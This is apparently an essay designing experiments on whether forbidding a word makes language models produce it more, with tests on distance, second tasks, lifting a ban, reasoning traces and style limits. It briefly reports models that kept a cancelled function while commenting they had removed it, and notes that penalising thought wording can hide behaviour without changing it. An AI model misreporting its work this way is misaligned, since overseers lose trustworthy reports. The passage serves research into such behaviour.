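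One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to testing whether a model can tell what it intended to say. He made Claude appear to have answered "bread" where the word made no sense, and Claude called the answer an accident. When he added the concept of bread to Claude's activations from before the answer, Claude accepted it as intentional. Claude seems to have used its earlier internal state to judge the answer, though Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable.

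A model's claim that it obeyed an instruction can also be wrong. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) asked models to add several small functions to a program, then cancelled one of the requests. Models sometimes included the cancelled function beside a comment saying they had removed it. Researchers should therefore measure what a model does separately from what it reports doing.

### Telling and training

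An instruction affects a model only while it, or text that it influenced, is in the context, so OpenAI has to include its ban on goblins in Codex's prompt each time. Training changes the model's weights, so its effects remain in a new conversation without the instruction. In this respect, repeated practice in the think/no-think task is more like training than like a prompt, because people still remember the avoided words less well after the practice ends.

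*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) shows how differently telling and training can work. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws rules, such as a word limit or a request for capitals. Llama-3.1-8B followed 13.0% of the withdrawn rules. After training on correct responses, including examples that first listed which rules were in force and which were not, it followed 24.6%.

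The trained model could usually tell current rules from withdrawn ones, listing both correctly 92% of the time on conversations like those in its training. It had learned to obey rules better, apparently including the withdrawn ones. Training on single requests, which had no withdrawn rules, also raised the figure slightly, to 16.4%.

Showing the model what not to do helped. Varshney and Yadav paired responses that followed a withdrawn rule with responses that didn't, and trained the model to prefer the second kind. With 931 pairs, most of them of this type, the figure fell to 9.4%. When the researchers swapped the labels on half the pairs, the figure stayed at about 24%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The whole procedure also lowered the model's score on a general test of instruction-following from 72.5% to 66.0%.

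Training can also fail in a way that changing the prompt does not, because penalising the wording of a model's thoughts can remove the words but leave the behaviour they described.

### Test 1: forbidding a word or only mentioning it

A prohibition stays in the context as readable text, so it exposes the model to the target for as long as it is there. To separate the ban from this exposure, the control sentence should be as similar to the ban as possible:

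| Condition | Sentence added to a prompt about a farm |
|---|---|
| Absent | "Do not slam the gate." |
| Mentioned | "Do not frighten the sheep." |
| Forbidden | "Do not mention the sheep." |
| Requested | "Do please mention the sheep." |

"Do not frighten the sheep" has the same length, grammar and negation as the ban, and names the target in the same place. Grammar may matter because models tend to reuse sentence structures as well as words. In the hand-checked sample in *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), three models wrote more sentences like "She gave a book to Anna" after reading an unrelated sentence with that structure. The evidence was weaker for sentences like "She gave Anna a book".

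The researchers would then add the same neutral text after each sentence, perhaps 0, 50 or 500 tokens of it, and compare the target's probability at each distance *d*:

B(d) = log₂ p(target | forbidden, d) − log₂ p(target | mentioned, d)

If B is negative, the ban works. If it is zero, the ban has the same effect as a mention. A positive value at any distance would show that forbidding the word makes it more likely than naming it does, which is the result required to support a human-like mechanism. The ban's effect could also fade sooner than the effect of having read the word. B would then rise towards zero with distance without going above it, and researchers who compared only the forbidden and absent conditions might mistake this for a rebound. They should also count how often the target word appears in finished texts.

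Published studies cover parts of this test. Mann and colleagues varied the distance but had no control condition with a mention and no ban. Holtzman and West compared a ban with something close to a mention, but didn't vary the distance.

Varshney and Yadav report a result that looks more like a ban backfiring. They gave the untrained Llama model a reminder of the current rules. The model followed 14.8% of the withdrawn rules when the reminder listed only the current ones, and 38.0% when it also listed the withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow". The researchers suggest that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule can prompt a small model to follow it. They didn't test a neutral listing of the same rules, for example as rules that another user had requested, so the heading itself may have helped, harmed or made no difference.

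### Test 2: a second task or filler text

ReboundBench added distracting text but did not give models a second task. Models have components called attention heads, but they may not have a supply of effort that a second task could use up, so experiments have to show whether two tasks compete inside a model.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models a main problem and a second task. Counting keywords lowered average accuracy on maths problems from 88.3% to 82.2%, but remembering three words made no difference. On analogies, remembering the words lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 38.5%. The comparison prompts left out the second task without adding filler in its place, so some of the drop could come from the longer prompt.

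Dai and Fan (2026) controlled for length in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They measured how many identical items a model could count, with and without another task, before it usually got the total wrong. With matched controls, such as a reading question, this limit was 90% to 103% of what it was without another task. Following a chain of links lowered it to 67% in Claude Sonnet 5. Applying a rule to a grid lowered it to 81% in Gemini 3.7 Flash, but that wasn't clearly different from the 91% with a matched control.

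Another of their tasks lowered the limit by 36% in one model and 28% in the other when they ran it once, but when they repeated it five times, it lowered the limit no more than the controls did. Dai and Fan say the evidence is limited and can't show whether the tasks share a resource or interfere in some other way.

An even closer control keeps the text the same and changes only the model's task. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, put sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The models either ignored the sums or solved them, then answered a question about the sentence. Solving the sums made GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini more likely to misread an absurd sentence as a sensible one. The other four models generally did no worse when they solved the sums than when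 they ignored them, so the presence of the sums in the text was enough to explain their errors.

People showed a similar pattern. The gap in accuracy between sensible and absurd sentences was 2.5 percentage points when there were no sums, 3.5 when people ignored the sums and 6.4 when they solved them. But only 14 people took part, too few for a statistical test.

None of these three experiments forbids a word. To test suppression, researchers could put Emura and Sugawara's sums after the ban and after the mention control, then have the model continue the text. The effect of the second task on the ban would be:

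extra effect = (forbidden − mentioned when solving) − (forbidden − mentioned when ignoring)

Suppose that when the model ignores the sums, the target appears in 10% of texts after a ban and 40% after a mention. When the model solves them, the figures are 25% and 40%. Solving the sums has weakened the ban's effect by 15 percentage points, but the ban still makes the target less common. A human-like reversal would need the target to appear more often after the ban than after the mention, for example in 50% of texts compared with 40%.

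The researchers should check that the model solved the sums correctly. They should also run the test with reasoning switched on and off, because a model that can write down each subtotal is more like a person working on paper than a person rehearsing digits in their head.

The content of the second task could help identify the cause. Ku and colleagues explain that when a system processes several things at once, those that share more features interfere more with each other. If this interference weakens the ban, a second task about farm animals should weaken it more than an equally difficult set of sums. If the tasks draw on one general resource, the subject should make less difference.

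### Test 3: lifting the ban

Rebound in people begins when the experimenter lifts the ban, and the person keeps any changes that suppression has made to memory. In a model, lifting a ban could mean adding "That instruction no longer applies" or deleting the instruction. The difference matters because the model's next word depends only on its weights and its context. If researchers delete the ban and everything written under it, and recalculate any stored values computed while it was there, the model is in the same position as one that never received the ban.

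If only the instruction to avoid a topic is deleted, the model's own earlier writing may still mention that topic. In an example from *Nothing to See Here* (2026), a user asks for a schedule to share with Sam, adds a relative's medical appointment, then writes "Actually, don't mention that one." GLM-5.2 left the appointment out of the schedule but told Sam that it would "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out". Deleting the user's instruction after that reply would leave the appointment in the conversation. GPT-5.5 did the same task without naming the appointment.

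A test of rebound needs two stages. The model first writes a passage about a farm, with sheep forbidden, mentioned or never named. Every prompt also asks for short sentences, so that "The earlier instructions no longer apply" makes sense in all three groups. The model then writes a second passage, and the researchers measure how often it includes sheep. These percentages are invented:

| What remains from the first stage | Sheep never named | Sheep mentioned | Sheep forbidden |
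|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and the model's own passage | 20% | 34% | 44% |
| The model's own passage only | 20% | 22% | 29% |
| Instructions and a supplied passage without sheep | 28% | 41% | 44% |
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, sheep appear 24 points more often after a ban than when nobody named them. A mention alone accounts for 14 of those points, which leaves an apparent rebound of 10. But some of that rebound could arise because many models in the mention group would already have described the sheep in their first passage and might move on to something else, much as people may grow bored with the bear.

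To deal with this, every group in the third row gets the same first passage, with no sheep in it. The rebound shrinks to 3 points. With 1,000 second passages per group, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, so that difference could easily be chance. With 5,000, the margin would be about 2 points, and a difference of 3 would be reasonably good evidence.

The second row still has a 7-point difference after the instructions are deleted. Only the first passages differ between the groups, so the effect must come from what the model wrote or left out. The last row has to be equal across the groups, apart from chance. If it isn't, something from the first stage remained after the deletion.

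A clear difference in the third row would be evidence for a human-like rebound, but it wouldn't show what caused it, because a model might treat the end of the ban as a sign that the user now wants sheep. Finding no difference would be evidence against rebound. The model might also keep avoiding sheep after the ban ends, so that they appear less often than in the mention group.

Zhu's results make this third outcome plausible for small models. In his main comparison, the user asked for two, five or eight extra functions and later cancelled one. Qwen3-8B still included the cancelled function in 1.1%, 23.8% and 40.3% of programs respectively. The model had written nothing before the final program, so the earlier requests alone were enough to cause the error. Two stronger models never made it in about 600 programs each.

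Zhu also tested deletion by replacing the conversation with a single list of current requirements. The cancelled function then appeared in none of 2,968 programs. In a separate comparison, a short note that the request had been withdrawn lowered the rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length had no clear effect.

These experiments come close to test 3, but they cancel a requirement, not a prohibition. Varshney and Yadav included forbidden words in their conversations but left them out when measuring whether withdrawn rules persisted. About 94% of the model's ordinary responses avoided those words anyway, so avoiding them after the ban ended would be weak evidence that the ban had persisted. A test of rebound needs words that the model would otherwise use fairly often.

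### Test 4: the reasoning trace or the answer

A person can think about a white bear without saying so. To test whether a reasoning model can show a similar separation between its reasoning and its answer, researchers could give it the same writing task several times and forbid it to mention sheep only in the answer, only in the reasoning trace, or in both. A control prompt would mention sheep without forbidding them. The other prompts would have to make clear where the ban applies.

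If banning sheep from the answer makes the model monitor for them, sheep should appear more often in the trace than they do when the prompt only mentions them. Researchers should count reminders such as "I must avoid sheep" separately from plans to describe the sheep in the barn. They could then delete the reminders from some traces and let the model continue. If it breaks the ban more often without them, the reminders were helping. If it breaks the ban less often, they were backfiring, as ironic process theory would predict under cognitive load.

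A prompt that forbids sheep only in the reasoning trace tests for something closer to rebound, because the ban ends when the answer begins. If the effect resembles the human one, the answer should mention sheep more often than it does after a prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them. If it mentions them less often, the model has probably applied the ban to the answer too.

GPT-OSS-20B complied better with the rules of Taboo when it reasoned first. With reasoning, its descriptions never contained the forbidden words themselves, though some contained words with the same root. This fits the idea that written checking helps, but Candussio and colleagues measured the descriptions and didn't remove checks from the reasoning to see whether compliance fell. Kwon and colleagues gave instructions about formats, such as capitals, so their results can't show whether a forbidden topic moves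 between the reasoning trace and the answer.

### Test 5: a style limit on different kinds of task

Inner speech helps people remember a list of words, while describing a face can make them worse at recognising it. If a model's written words play similar roles, the same kind of restriction should harm one task and help another. Researchers could try two bans on two tasks, using a model that does worse at matching faces when it reasons in writing:

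| Ban on the reasoning trace | Sums with several steps | Matching faces |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and number words | Less accurate | Little change |
| Words for facial features | Little change | More accurate |

We should expect these results if the content of the words matters. Each ban is also a control for the other, much as tapping is in experiments on inner speech, because both force the model to write in an unfamiliar way. If that unfamiliarity is the main problem, both bans should lower accuracy on both tasks. If accuracy doesn't change, the model may not need the trace, or it may have found a way around the ban.

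Liu and colleagues' experiments include suitable tasks for the second column, such as the artificial grammars, but varied whether models reasoned in writing, not which words they could use. Kwon and colleagues restricted the style of the reasoning but didn't compare tasks where written reasoning helps performance with tasks where it hurts.

Models often ignore instructions about their traces, so the researchers might have to block the forbidden words with software, as Candussio and colleagues did for answers. They would still need to look for substitutes, such as Roman numerals or number words in another language. Comparing only the traces in which the model followed the instruction would be misleading, because models tend to follow it more on easier questions.
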